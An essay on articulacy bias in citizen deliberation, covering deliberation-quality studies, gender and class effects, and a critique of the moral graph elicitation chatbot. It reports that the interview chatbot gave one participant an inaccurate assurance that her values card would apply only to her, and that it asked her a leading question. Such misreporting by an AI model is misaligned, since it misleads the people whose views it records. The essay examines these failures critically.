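Gerber and colleagues then took each participant's best score on each item over the whole discussion, and recorded whether it reached a high standard at least once. From these results they estimated everyone's "deliberative ability", using a model from educational testing:

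log-odds that person *i* reaches standard *j* = γ*ⱼ* × (β*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)

Here β is the person's ability, α is the difficulty of the standard, and γ is how sharply the standard separates more able people from less able ones. An average participant had a 70% chance of telling a personal story and a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification, the hardest standard. One participant in ten met all six standards.

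Participants who described themselves as working class scored 0.39 lower on β than the others, about half a standard deviation. When Gerber and colleagues let the gap vary by region, it disappeared among Western Europeans, but was about 0.66 among Spanish and Portuguese participants and about 1.02 among Central and Eastern Europeans. If γ is 2 for sophisticated justification, someone of average ability has a 37% chance of giving one, and someone a full point lower has a 7% chance. No working-class participant from Central or Eastern Europe gave a sophisticated justification.

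Neither gender nor education made a detectable difference. The result for education is weak evidence, because the only question about it was when people had finished their education, and the answers do not cleanly separate graduates from everyone else.

It isn't clear why the class gap was confined to some regions. Gerber and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants were newer to discussing European affairs, since the gap was larger for the countries that had joined the EU most recently. Translation may also have contributed, because the coders read only English, French and German speeches in the original. Adjusting for this did not change the results, but a simple adjustment would not account for translation affecting some speakers more than others. For example, an interpreter who shortens sentences may disadvantage hesitant speakers more than fluent speakers.

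### Good reasoning or an educated style

The coders judged the form of an argument, not whether its reasons were true or important. Gerber and colleagues chose this approach because deliberative theory has no outside standard for what counts as a good reason. As a result, someone who makes three well-formed arguments from false immigration figures can score 3 for justification, while the baker's neighbour, who knows something the others don't, scores 1 at best. Gerber and colleagues draw no conclusions about how working-class participants reason inwardly.

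Still, the form helps listeners. From the baker's story alone, a stranger can't tell whether the speaker wants a right to work or just faster paperwork. Joe's comment about his sister's letter had the same problem. A low score for justification can therefore indicate that others may misunderstand the speaker, even when it is a poor measure of how well the speaker thinks.

Young and other critics expected storytelling to suit people less practised at formal argument. At EuroPolis, the people who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to tell stories and to meet the other standards of good deliberation. Gerber and colleagues conclude that some people are good deliberators all round.

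Some of the class gap in "ability" may reflect how often people spoke, because the comparison does not adjust for the number of speeches. The scores record each person's best moment, so people who speak often have more chances to reach every standard. If someone has a 10% chance of giving a sophisticated justification in any one speech, the chance of doing so at least once is 27% after three speeches and 65% after ten. Later researchers cite Marlène Gerber's separate study of participation at EuroPolis, *Equal Partners in Dialogue?* (2015), as evidence that women, younger people and less-educated people spoke less there.

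Discussions between citizens and politicians provide another check on what such scores measure. In 2018, the Finnish municipality of Korsholm held facilitated discussions about merging with a neighbouring city. *When citizens met politicians* (2021) reports that the politicians dominated the discussions and also scored higher for quality. Politicians know the issues and regularly argue in public, so practice probably explains much of their scores. But women scored higher than men, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such scores simply favour a masculine style. Anyone could attend, so the women who came may have been unusually confident speakers.

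### Who changed whose mind

Gerber and colleagues found no sign that other participants at EuroPolis moved towards the views of the better-graded speakers, as they should have if those speakers had an unfair influence. The most skilled tenth changed their opinions about as much as everyone else, and their initial opinions did not predict where the others ended up. However, this tenth was fewer than 20 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

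People did change their views on immigration more in groups where the average level of justification was higher. That level was unrelated to the direction of the change, as one would expect if both sides made well-argued speeches. The estimate for the amount of change is only about twice its standard error and comes from 13 groups. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that arguments matter, but the groups with higher levels of justification may have differed in other ways too.

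Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, looked for the influence of privilege in five US Deliberative Polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Four of the polls took place online, by voice only. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long or how often they spoke. In the discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, and white participants for 13.

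Siu then checked whether each group moved towards or away from the opinions its more privileged members had held beforehand. If those members had no special influence, about half the groups should move towards their opinions.

| Privileged participants | Share of groups moving towards their initial opinion |
|---|---|
| Men | 51.5% |
| People with a four-year degree | 54.2% |
| People earning $60,000 or more | 52.6% |
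| White people | 48.4% |

These averages over the five polls are close to 50%, though the figure for graduates ranged from 44.8% in one poll to 71.4% in another. Siu also found that people who talked more did not have more influence. That result comes from two of the polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify the speakers.

Siu used a simpler measure of speech than the Discourse Quality Index, counting the reasons people gave. For example, "Free trade is harmful because it takes away jobs from the United States" contains one reason. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons, as did groups with more white members. Siu suggests that people with high status may feel less need to justify themselves. But this compares groups, so it does not show that less-educated individuals gave more reasons. Having graduates in the room may have made everyone assume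 that the reasons were obvious.

### How both results can hold

The class gap at EuroPolis is in how coders graded people's speech, while Siu's most reassuring result concerns whose opinions prevailed. One group can receive higher grades for its speech without its opinions prevailing, because participants also learn from briefings and experts, privileged people often disagree with one another, and everyone answers the final questionnaire alone. A good point may also make others think even if it is put clumsily.

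In an online Deliberative Poll of young Americans in May 2021, men who spoke talked for about 34% longer than women who spoke on the first day, and 54% longer on the second. People with less education had nearly four times the odds of saying nothing on the first day. Yet after the discussions, groups' opinions had moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members in only 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how the researchers defined advantage.

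These findings are reassuring about domination but less so about articulacy bias, because all these researchers measured opinions with fixed-choice questionnaires, which cover only proposals that somebody had already written down. Suppose the county's questionnaire has a question about whether software should rank housing applicants but none about appeals. Joe fails to explain his concern, nobody else raises it, and the group's average on the software question does not change. By Siu's method, nobody dominated Joe, even though his reason is missing from the record.

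A citizens' assembly that writes its own recommendations depends much more on what its members manage to say than a Deliberative Poll does. Deliberative Polls usually don't end with a joint text, so evidence from them cannot settle whether fluent members have too much influence over the drafting. To find out, researchers could interview assembly members privately beforehand, list each person's concerns, and count how many reach the final text.

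Siu's measure also compares social groups rather than more and less articulate speakers. A plumber counts as less privileged even if they explain things well. If articulate people of all backgrounds had more influence than inarticulate ones, a comparison by education or income could miss much of that difference. The EuroPolis analysis of skilled speakers is more directly relevant, but it is small.

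### When women are outnumbered

The strongest evidence on speaking time comes from a randomised experiment. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. Each group discussed, without a moderator, how to divide money its members would earn in a later task. If everyone spoke equally, each person would take 20% of the talking time.

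| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than her share, and women spoke their full share only when there were four of them. Requiring unanimity helped women who were outnumbered, probably because the group needed everyone's agreement. It also helped outnumbered men, so a man alone with four women took nearly 29% of the speaking time.

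After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Under majority rule, no lone woman was her group's top choice. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in talking time account for about 59% of the effect of group composition and decision rule on the gap in perceived influence. They randomised the groups but not how long members talked, so this estimate is less certain than the gaps in the table.

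The women were assigned to groups at random, so the lone women were, on average, as well-spoken as the women who sat with three others. They spoke less because of their situation. William Labov's interviews with Leon, though less controlled, also suggested that the situation affects how much a person says. Offering the lone women a course in public speaking would therefore address at most part of the problem.

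In *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Karpowitz and Mendelberg report that when men outnumbered women under majority rule, men were more likely to cut women off with a "no" or a change of subject, and less likely to encourage them with words such as "good point". These groups' decisions were also less generous to the poor. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report that women who met mostly hostile interruptions came to be seen as less influential, both by themselves and by others.

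Listeners may also give women less credit than men for the same words. *When citizens met politicians* cites an experiment by Edana Beauvais in which people were more willing to revise their opinions after a man's counterargument than after an identical one from a woman. This is closer to testimonial injustice than to articulacy bias, but a woman who expects it may say less, so her view is missing from the record too.

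The experiment does not contradict Siu's finding that men and women spoke equally, because Siu's groups did not have to reach a joint decision and had moderators who invited everyone to speak. Karpowitz and colleagues recruited only white, non-Hispanic people and varied only gender, so a lone tenant among homeowners may not respond in the same way.

### People who stay silent

The European Citizens' Panels brought together 800 randomly selected people in 2021 and 2022 to discuss the future of the European Union. Like the county's panel, they had to produce recommendations. A researcher observed six of the weekend sessions and saw that women, young people and those with less education tended to speak less. The researcher then interviewed ten participants several times each.

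Some participants kept quiet because they felt out of place in the grand rooms of the European Parliament and thought it was not for them to speak. Others thought they knew too little to say anything useful. They had not chosen their topics, which included the rule of law and the EU's place in the world, and found the briefing document hard to read. The first kind of silence resembles the lack of political confidence that Bourdieu described. The second may be a sensible choice for someone who has no view yet. One sixteen-year-old, however, had views but didn't think she could state them well enough to be worth hearing. She explained that with more knowledge she could have said everything she thought.

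Ten interviews can show why people stayed silent, but not how common each reason was. The researcher also interviewed people only in French and English, which may have left out some of those with the most to say about struggling to take part. In EuroPolis, participants with lower deliberative scores were more likely to report having kept thoughts to themselves for fear of others' reactions, though the correlation was modest (−0.28).

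Language creates a more basic barrier. Luxembourg's Biergerkommitee Lëtzebuerg 2050, a citizens' assembly on the country's future, worked in Luxembourgish, French and German without interpreters. In *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly*, Verhasselt (2026) reports that participants mostly described the discussions as respectful and of high quality. They thought that using three languages let people of different backgrounds contribute, but could also limit who took part.

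Members could speak whichever of the three languages they spoke best if they could follow the other two. That makes it easier to express a view (*e*) but asks more of the listeners (*r*). Verhasselt (2026), in *Deliberative democracy amidst the Tower of Babel*, explains that organisers admitted only people who understood all three. In Luxembourg, 83% of residents speak three or more languages, but the requirement still excludes some residents, and nobody could ask them how equal the discussion felt. The participants' satisfaction is therefore good evidence only about people who met the language requirement.

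A second Luxembourg assembly, the Klima-Biergerrot on climate policy, required fluency in only one of its languages. It provided interpreters and some groups in which everyone spoke the same language. Verhasselt concludes that looser language requirements can widen participation if organisers pay for the support participants need. Even then, what these participants say can still be lost if the interpretation is poor.

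### What organisers can change

Facilitation is the usual remedy, and Siu thinks trained moderators may be the main reason privileged people did not dominate the five polls. This is plausible, but all five polls also had balanced briefings and access to experts, and there was no comparison without moderators. EuroPolis and Korsholm had facilitators too, yet the class gap in scores remained at EuroPolis and the politicians still dominated in Korsholm. The evidence suggests that facilitated groups can be fairly equal, but it does not show that facilitation reliably makes them so.

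How facilitators run discussions seems to matter. At the European Citizens' Panels, younger participants liked starting with general questions before moving on to technical ones, and women and young people joined in more as the sessions went on. Repeated invitations to speak could backfire. One young woman panicked whenever her facilitator called on her, however kindly, and did not say what she had meant to. People who stayed silent because they felt ignorant needed information first. Short videos or a plain guide to how the EU makes decisions, provided well before the first meeting, would probably have helped them more than encouragement.

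A facilitator can also become the most influential person in the group. In public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu found that discussion leaders strongly influenced what their groups concluded. A quiet participant might talk more with a sympathetic leader and still end up with the leader's opinion, a risk that also applies to AI mediators.

Small groups are less frightening than a hall of 200 people, but they do not guarantee equality. The lone women who took 13% of the talking time were in groups of only five. The experiment suggests that who is in each group matters as well as how many. An organiser dividing four women and sixteen men into four groups of five could put one woman in each group, which looks fair, or put all four in the same group. If the groups decide by majority, the second arrangement gives the women a better chance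 to speak, although the other three groups will hear no women.

Organisers can also change the decision rule. Unanimity suits groups with few women, while majority rule suits groups with a large majority of women. Karpowitz and Mendelberg note that requiring consensus can slow decisions and favour people who want to keep things as they are. In a dispute over the housing software, one defender of the current system could block Joe's right of appeal by refusing to agree.

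**Separate meetings** let disadvantaged people talk among themselves first. In the 2012 experiment, women in all-female groups talked for longer on average than women in mixed groups with a female majority. Men in all-male groups saw no similar benefit. Karpowitz and Mendelberg add that the effects of single-sex groups also depended on the decision rule. Fraser's counterpublics were meant to work similarly, but over years.

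When people talk for longer in a separate meeting, the rest of the panel benefits only if it hears their points. If the county's housing applicants met alone first, they could list the concerns they most want to raise and present the list to the full panel. Organisers could test whether this works by holding the separate meeting for a random selection of panels and comparing how many of the applicants' concerns appear in each panel's recommendations.

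## How a chatbot interview turns talk into a values card

If the county's housing applicants met alone before the full panel, they would still have to put their own list of concerns into words. A language model could help all of them at once, each in private. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a detailed attempt at this, called moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, with a grant from OpenAI, and tried it with 500 Americans in 2023.

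Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks what to do about a pregnancy, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers, and the interview produced a values card. Participants then judged whether some cards were wiser than others, and those judgments linked the cards into a "moral graph" that developers could use to train a model.

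### What the interviewer looks for

Klingefjord and colleagues define values, following Charles Taylor, as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. You need one that is open, but only as a means to having dinner. If you also look for somewhere that allows an intimate conversation, that criterion reflects something you care about in friendship. A values card lists criteria of this second kind, under a title and a one-sentence summary.

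The list is supposed to separate people who use the same word for different things. Three of the published cards are about honesty. One lists doubts about the evidence for a claim, another lists ways a listener could misunderstand it, and the third lists bodily sensations by which a speaker can tell whether they mean what they are saying. An open survey question might have produced the answer "honesty" three times. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore a card's title and summary, which the model generates, and look at the list.

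This format should suit Denise, the care worker who could only say that you treat people how you'd want to be treated. She may not be able to define respect, but she can probably say what she watches for while a resident does up his shirt, such as whether his hand is still reaching for the next button. The format suits people less well if their views take the form of a rule or a political demand. Klingefjord and colleagues do not count a rule or slogan as a value, though they think it may have a value behind it.

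### From the first answer to the card

The chatbot first shows the chosen question and asks what ChatGPT should consider in its response. Suppose a participant picks the parent's question and types, "Take the computer off him." The chatbot can then continue in four ways. The questions in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Follow-up | When it helps | What the chatbot might ask |
|---|---|---|
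| Similar choices | Usually at the start | When you decide to be firm with a child, what do you pay attention to? |
| The good behind a rule | The answer is a rule or slogan | What good thing would taking the computer away make possible? |
| Personal history | The participant can't answer | When did you last have to be firm like this, and what did you notice? |
| Role models | No story comes to mind | Whom do you admire for how they handle children, and what would they look for? |

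This order makes sense for people who have trouble with abstract questions. Someone who cannot name a principle may be able to tell a story or, failing that, describe a person they know, such as an aunt.

Once the chatbot has some criteria, it should check that they matter to the participant for their own sake. *Our Tech*, an undated Meaning Alignment Institute web page, describes this as double-checking that the chatbot is not "incepting values in people's minds". The chatbot then drafts the card, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied.

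Many people ended up with an existing card instead of the one the model had drafted for them. The system kept a pool of cards, which started empty. After drafting a new card, it searched the pool for cards with similar lists, and a model judged whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. If none did, the system added the new card to the pool.

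About 485 people completed a card, and the final graph had 85 cards. If the graph contains every card in the pool, roughly 400 people were given a card first drafted for somebody else. The first person to express a value therefore had the most influence on its wording.

Merging could help Joe. Suppose the pool already has Anna's card about being able to put your case to a person, and the model matches Joe's card to it. His concern then counts alongside hers, in words strangers can follow. But Joe's list might also have included "whether the person on the phone can change anything", which Anna's left out. The model should merge two cards only if their authors would regard any such difference as an oversight. If it wrongly decides they would, Joe's point is lost, because the published procedure has no step for adding it to Anna's card.

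### A card called "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview about the Christian girl's question. They chose the participant whose first answer a model had rated the most ideological, so it is a hard case rather than a typical one. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have an abortion, which the participant considered murder. The table compares each of the participant's answers, in order, with the chatbot's next message, which in the last row is the values card.

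| What she wrote | Kept | Added | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is sacred, the baby feels pain and has a soul, and abortion is murder | Life is sacred; religious teaching should guide action | Little | The baby's pain and soul; the charge of murder |
| God forbids killing and made no exception for babies | Faith influences her decisions | Little | The commandment and her argument from it |
| She once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself | It was a personal decision at a particular time | She was torn between her situation and her faith | Her admission that she was thinking of herself |
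| Her faith has matured and she is no longer pro-choice | Her faith has developed | She values maturing and reflecting | What she changed her mind about |
| She thinks of others' feelings; back then she was scared and did not fully consider the outcome | Fear, others' feelings and outcomes | She considers full outcomes when she decides | That she had failed to do so |
| The Bible guides Christians in almost any situation | She consults the Bible | It may make her more confident | How far the Bible's guidance extends |
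| Yes, it makes her more confident and more aligned in her values | Religious belief guides decisions | Loyalty and blessing; the beliefs of any user | The Bible, the baby, her fear, other people's feelings |

The chatbot made its clearest mistake after her fifth answer. She had described failing to think through the consequences, but it presented thinking them through as something she does. She may have learned to do so since, but she hadn't said that. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in nearly the same words. That question may have been the check against putting values in people's minds, but it was a leading one.

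Under the finished card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations where those beliefs guide decisions, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing, and most of the list repeats the title.

Her answers contained enough for a much more specific card. It could have listed what the Bible teaches about the choice, how the choice would affect others, including the baby, and whether fear is making the person think only of herself. The chatbot's questions had drawn out most of this and got her beyond her opening slogans, but the card left it out.

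She answered, "Yes exactly", but added that this applied only if the person was a Christian. She believed other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values and would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. She refused again, and it told her the aim was to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically". She then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it.

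The transcript contains no amended card, although changing "the user" to "a Christian user" would have met her condition. She had stated that condition clearly three times, so the loss falls on *r*, the reader's part, rather than on her expression. Calling it articulacy bias would also require evidence that the chatbot would have changed the card for someone who made the same objection more smoothly. It may instead have refused to write a card that favoured one religion, however well anyone asked.

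### What the chatbot told her about its use

The chatbot's assurances conflict with the purpose of the project. The chatbot's opening question was about how ChatGPT should answer other people. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, gives the goal as one model that works across ideological groups and cultures. Klingefjord told the company recruiting the participants that the institute wanted to avoid "1,000 different models, all fine-tuned on individual preferences".

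Her card went into the shared graph, where participants favoured another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count the change as a further reduction in ideology. But she had begun with a commandment that she thought the girl had to obey regardless of conscience, and the new card gives conscience much more authority.

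They also write that 89% of people whose card ranked lower endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, but elsewhere in the paper, 89% is the share of participants who agreed that their value ended up in a fair position. Someone can think a vote was fair and still prefer the losing side, so the figure is weak evidence that she, or anyone like her, came to prefer the card about conscience.

The graph links values to contexts, which could support the assurance when the user is a Christian girl, since this participant wanted such a girl to get help following her religion. But a context can be as broad as "When advising someone in distress", which also covers a distressed Muslim. Klingefjord and colleagues want cards to apply beyond the question that produced them. When they offered participants a mixture of cards, people chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from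 the other questions 38.3% of the time. They present this as a success, though this participant objected to that kind of wider use.

GPT-4 probably improvised the assurance, and a newer model might not make the same mistake. Organisers can avoid relying on the model by writing their own explanation of how the cards will be used and showing it to everyone before the interview. In this case, her acceptance is evidence only that she approved of the card for personal use.

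### What the percentages measure

In the trial, 97% of participants reached a values card, which is impressive for a task that took a median of 15 minutes, including the later judgments about wisdom. But the figure measures only completion, and it presumably includes the woman whose condition never appeared on her card. In a footnote to its report, the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that there is not always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. People can therefore reach a card even when the interview has not explained their first answer.

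The paper also reports that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether "the values you submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, and a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. Because the question combines a participant's own card with other people's, someone who disliked their own card but liked the ones they voted for could still agree. A better survey would ask only about the participant's own card, and separate its content from its wording. Interviewers in *AI and My Values* similarly asked participants to distinguish their values from their voice. When the AI's assessment differed from a participant's own, they also asked whether the AI had got the participant wrong or noticed something the participant had missed.

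The paper gives a figure of 95% for merged cards but not the number of people it is based on. According to the published procedure, participants did not see their own new card before the system looked for a match, so they could judge whether the existing card was close enough but could not compare it with one written for them.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether people who began with slogans felt less well represented. A model rated first answers as more ideological if they repeated political talking points, passed strong judgment on other people's lives or tried to persuade the reader. The ratings did not correlate with how well represented people felt. This is encouraging for anyone who can only offer a slogan at first, but it is a poor test of articulacy, because an eloquent preacher could get a high rating and someone who typed "not sure, depends" would get a low one. There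 was also little variation to explain, since nearly everybody felt represented.

The best evidence that the interview adds something comes from two comparison studies, each with 300 people. Those participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's, without an interviewer. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question, including whether people felt their contributions expressed what they cared about. However, it also gave participants different things to read and judge, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the help with wording alone.

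For articulacy bias, the differences between participants matter more than the averages, but the paper doesn't break its results down by education, first language or length of answer. In its own report, the institute compares people by politics, gender and age, and says it hopes to test income "and other factors soon". Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the interview works only for liberals.

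An average of 89.1% could hide a large gap. If one participant in ten had real trouble putting values into words, and only half of that group felt represented, the average would still be 89.1% as long as about 93% of everyone else felt represented. The institute released data about participants and their contributions. If the data include the interviews, a researcher could compare people who wrote little with people who wrote a lot, and check how often the chatbot made the changes each group requested.

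The people most likely to struggle may not have been in the sample. It matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, but everyone in it came from the online panel of Prolific (2024), whose account of the project praises participants' articulate answers. The company advertises the panel's "comprehensive free-text responses" and screens new members for comprehension. Klingefjord told the company that the team had been unsure whether people would be "sophisticated enough" for such a demanding task, and that a pilot with 50 people went surprisingly well. The study's results are good evidence about people who regularly complete written tasks for money, but much weaker evidence about Joe, who gave the county's form two short sentences.

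### Specific values or a favoured genre

The interview probably helps people be specific. Another participant had answered the Christian girl with a long paragraph about finding someone who would give her information and not push her into anything. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) quotes the chatbot's reply, which summarised this as supporting decisions that reflect a person's own values and needs, without imposing other people's agendas. The summary is shorter and mostly faithful, though it leaves out the point about information. About 71% of participants in the trial said the process had clarified their thinking. If Taylor is right about articulation, some of that clarity may have come from changing the value.

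The interview also relieves people of some of the work of stating their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory ways of setting AI behaviour make people responsible for producing and communicating their values, which may widen inequalities between people who can take part and those who can't. Li wants practitioners to provide the support people need, and a patient interviewer is one form of that support.

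But the interview helps people express their values in a particular style. A values card is personal and introspective, and often describes feelings. "Embodied Authenticity", one of the honesty cards, includes "a sense of settledness". People who have been to therapy, kept a diary or discussed personal growth at work will probably recognise this language. Others may see a value mainly as a duty to God, parents or neighbours that holds however they feel about it. The interview can still produce a card for them, as it did for the woman who quoted the commandment, but the card may describe how they experience the duty instead of the duty itself.

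Political demands also fit the genre badly. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it is meant to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. The kibbutz member who told Kohlberg's researchers that the community should control the drug was making such a statement. A chatbot following this definition would look for a personal choice behind the principle and might return a card about caring for neighbours. Similarly, Joe might get a card about feeling heard, which the county could satisfy by training its telephone staff to be kinder, without giving anyone a right of appeal.

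Moats and Ganguly argue that every form of participation favours some people and some kinds of contribution. Their examples include British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, whose rules of evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about cost rather than safety. They also note that most of the ten projects OpenAI funded in the same programme asked for principles, though they could have asked about problems or experiences. Joe's complaint about his sister's letter describes a problem, and he might state it better if the interviewer did not have to turn it into a values card.

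They doubt that the values found in such interviews are specific enough to be useful. They write that Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but that this wouldn't settle what ChatGPT should do. The criticism fits "Religious Adherence" well, but the better cards have lists that give fairly concrete guidance.

A typed interview also misses what people express without words. In a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, Moats and Ganguly had ChatGPT rewrite a grammar question to make it more local, and it produced a sentence about the festival of Durga Puja. After a long pause and some chuckling, one teacher said that such sentences would get the students smiling. Moats and Ganguly could not tell whether the teachers found the sentence charming or clumsy. Their human moderator could at least ask what the smiling meant, whereas they doubt that a model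 summarising the transcript would notice the ambivalence.

Defenders of the card can reply that no format is neutral. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that interviewers need some theory of values just to choose their questions. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know to ask about conflicts between truth and kindness. They think it is better to state such assumptions openly. They are right, and critics can see that the method excludes commandments because its definition is published. But stating the assumptions openly does not make the format suit everyone equally.

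The genre may favour some classes or cultures, but neither its critics nor its developers have yet tested it on groups that differ in those ways. A researcher could do so by having people with different amounts of schooling rate a set of new ChatGPT answers, then checking how well each person's card predicts their ratings. If the cards predicted graduates' ratings much better than those of people who left school early, the interview would be recording graduates' values more accurately, however satisfied both groups were.

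There appears to be no published trial outside the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues write that it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a global run with 100 questions and estimated that it would need $50,000 for participants and computing. The institute's later, undated list, *Research Applications*, includes a moral graph built from synthetic data and a proposal about housing policy in San Francisco, but no trial abroad. In late 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described the family of approaches that includes values cards as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

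A fair trial in Nigeria would require more than translating the questions. If the chatbot still treated a duty to one's parents as a rule based on something more personal, Nigerian participants could get cards much like the American ones, and the similarity would be weak evidence of what they value.

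## The case that AI help removes the inequality

Even if values cards suit some people better than others, Joe might do better with a chatbot than he did with the county's empty text box. A chatbot could have asked him what should have happened after his sister got her letter, turned his answer into a sentence about appeals, and checked it with him before anyone at the county read it.

AI could help with all three factors in the definition of articulacy bias. A patient interviewer could get more people to answer (*s*), drafting could make their answers more usable (*e*), and translation or a common format could help readers understand them (*r*). Giving everyone the same help can narrow the gap, because less articulate people have more to gain. Suppose the help halves every loss in the first section's hypothetical example, so that a 70% chance becomes 85% and a 90% chance becomes 95%. The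 chance of a correct record then rises from 0.77 to 0.88 in the more articulate group and from 0.39 to 0.65 in the other, and the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 23. To close it completely, the help would have to do more for the less articulate group.

### Answering, wording and reading

People are unlikely to answer a question they cannot follow. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, the system rewrote a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" to say how long babies born in Scotland were expected to live. These figures indicate how much official language could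 exclude people, but they don't measure how many more people answer once a model has simplified it.

A chatbot can also give people time to think before they have to speak in front of others. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, describe assemblies in Japan that use a tool called Cartographer. After hearing an expert, each member answers the tool's questions alone and works out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The members at each table look at their results together on a screen before the discussion starts. Chwalisz and colleagues think this helps stop the most confident people from dominating, but they don't compare these tables with ones that didn't use the tool.

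But AI may put some people off. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 Germans by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants were judging descriptions, so a good experience with a real system might change their minds. Still, if the people who find it hardest to state their views also distrust AI, offering them a chatbot could lower *s*.

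The surest way to get an answer from everybody is to have an AI answer for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes, and can then write opinions for them in debates they may not even know about. Nobody has to leave an answer blank, but the agent can give an opinion the user never held. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that an agent needs to ask people about the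 specific question being debated.

Drafting is the most obvious way to help with wording. Sharoff argues that language models can turn a personal story into the kind of structured argument that institutions expect. Joe's story about the letter could become "People who are refused housing aid should be able to reach someone who can change the decision." Evidence from the workplace is encouraging. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which language models brought less skilled workers closer to the level of their more skilled colleagues. However, only Joe can tell whether a fluent paragraph contains what he meant, while an employer can usually tell whether a worker's output is good.

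Summerfield and colleagues also cite an experiment that put a language model into mixed groups of Afghan men and women discussing contentious political issues. This led the women to contribute a wider range of ideas. The result is relevant because it concerns people who are often at a disadvantage in discussions. But the women may have been holding back because of the men, as the outnumbered women in the American experiment probably were, rather than because they lacked words. The model may therefore have improved the situation without making anyone better at expressing a view.

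To improve the reader's part, Chwalisz and colleagues recommend live translation and captions, which let people follow one another's reasons in their own language. Good translation could have opened Luxembourg's trilingual assembly to residents who did not understand all three languages. Models can also reword messages within one language. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some people in divisive online political conversations an assistant that suggested rewordings, which they could accept, change or ignore. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the people with the assistant accepted about two thirds of its suggestions. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but nobody's position on the policy changed. The experiment shows that rewording can make a message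 better received, but not that the partners understood it more accurately, which is what *r* measures.

### Coaching people or writing for them

In a review, a version of which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Summerfield and colleagues list "deliberative upskilling" among the ways AI could strengthen democracy. They say little about how it would work, beyond suggesting that models could help people become better conversation partners. Tessler and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further, proposing that an AI talk to each participant alone before the group meets. It could explain the topic, help people test their assumptions, and act as a "deliberative coach", asking targeted questions until people can state their own views clearly. They suggest that this might offset differences in verbal ability, but they do not report a trial. They also warn that one-to-one coaching builds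 rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

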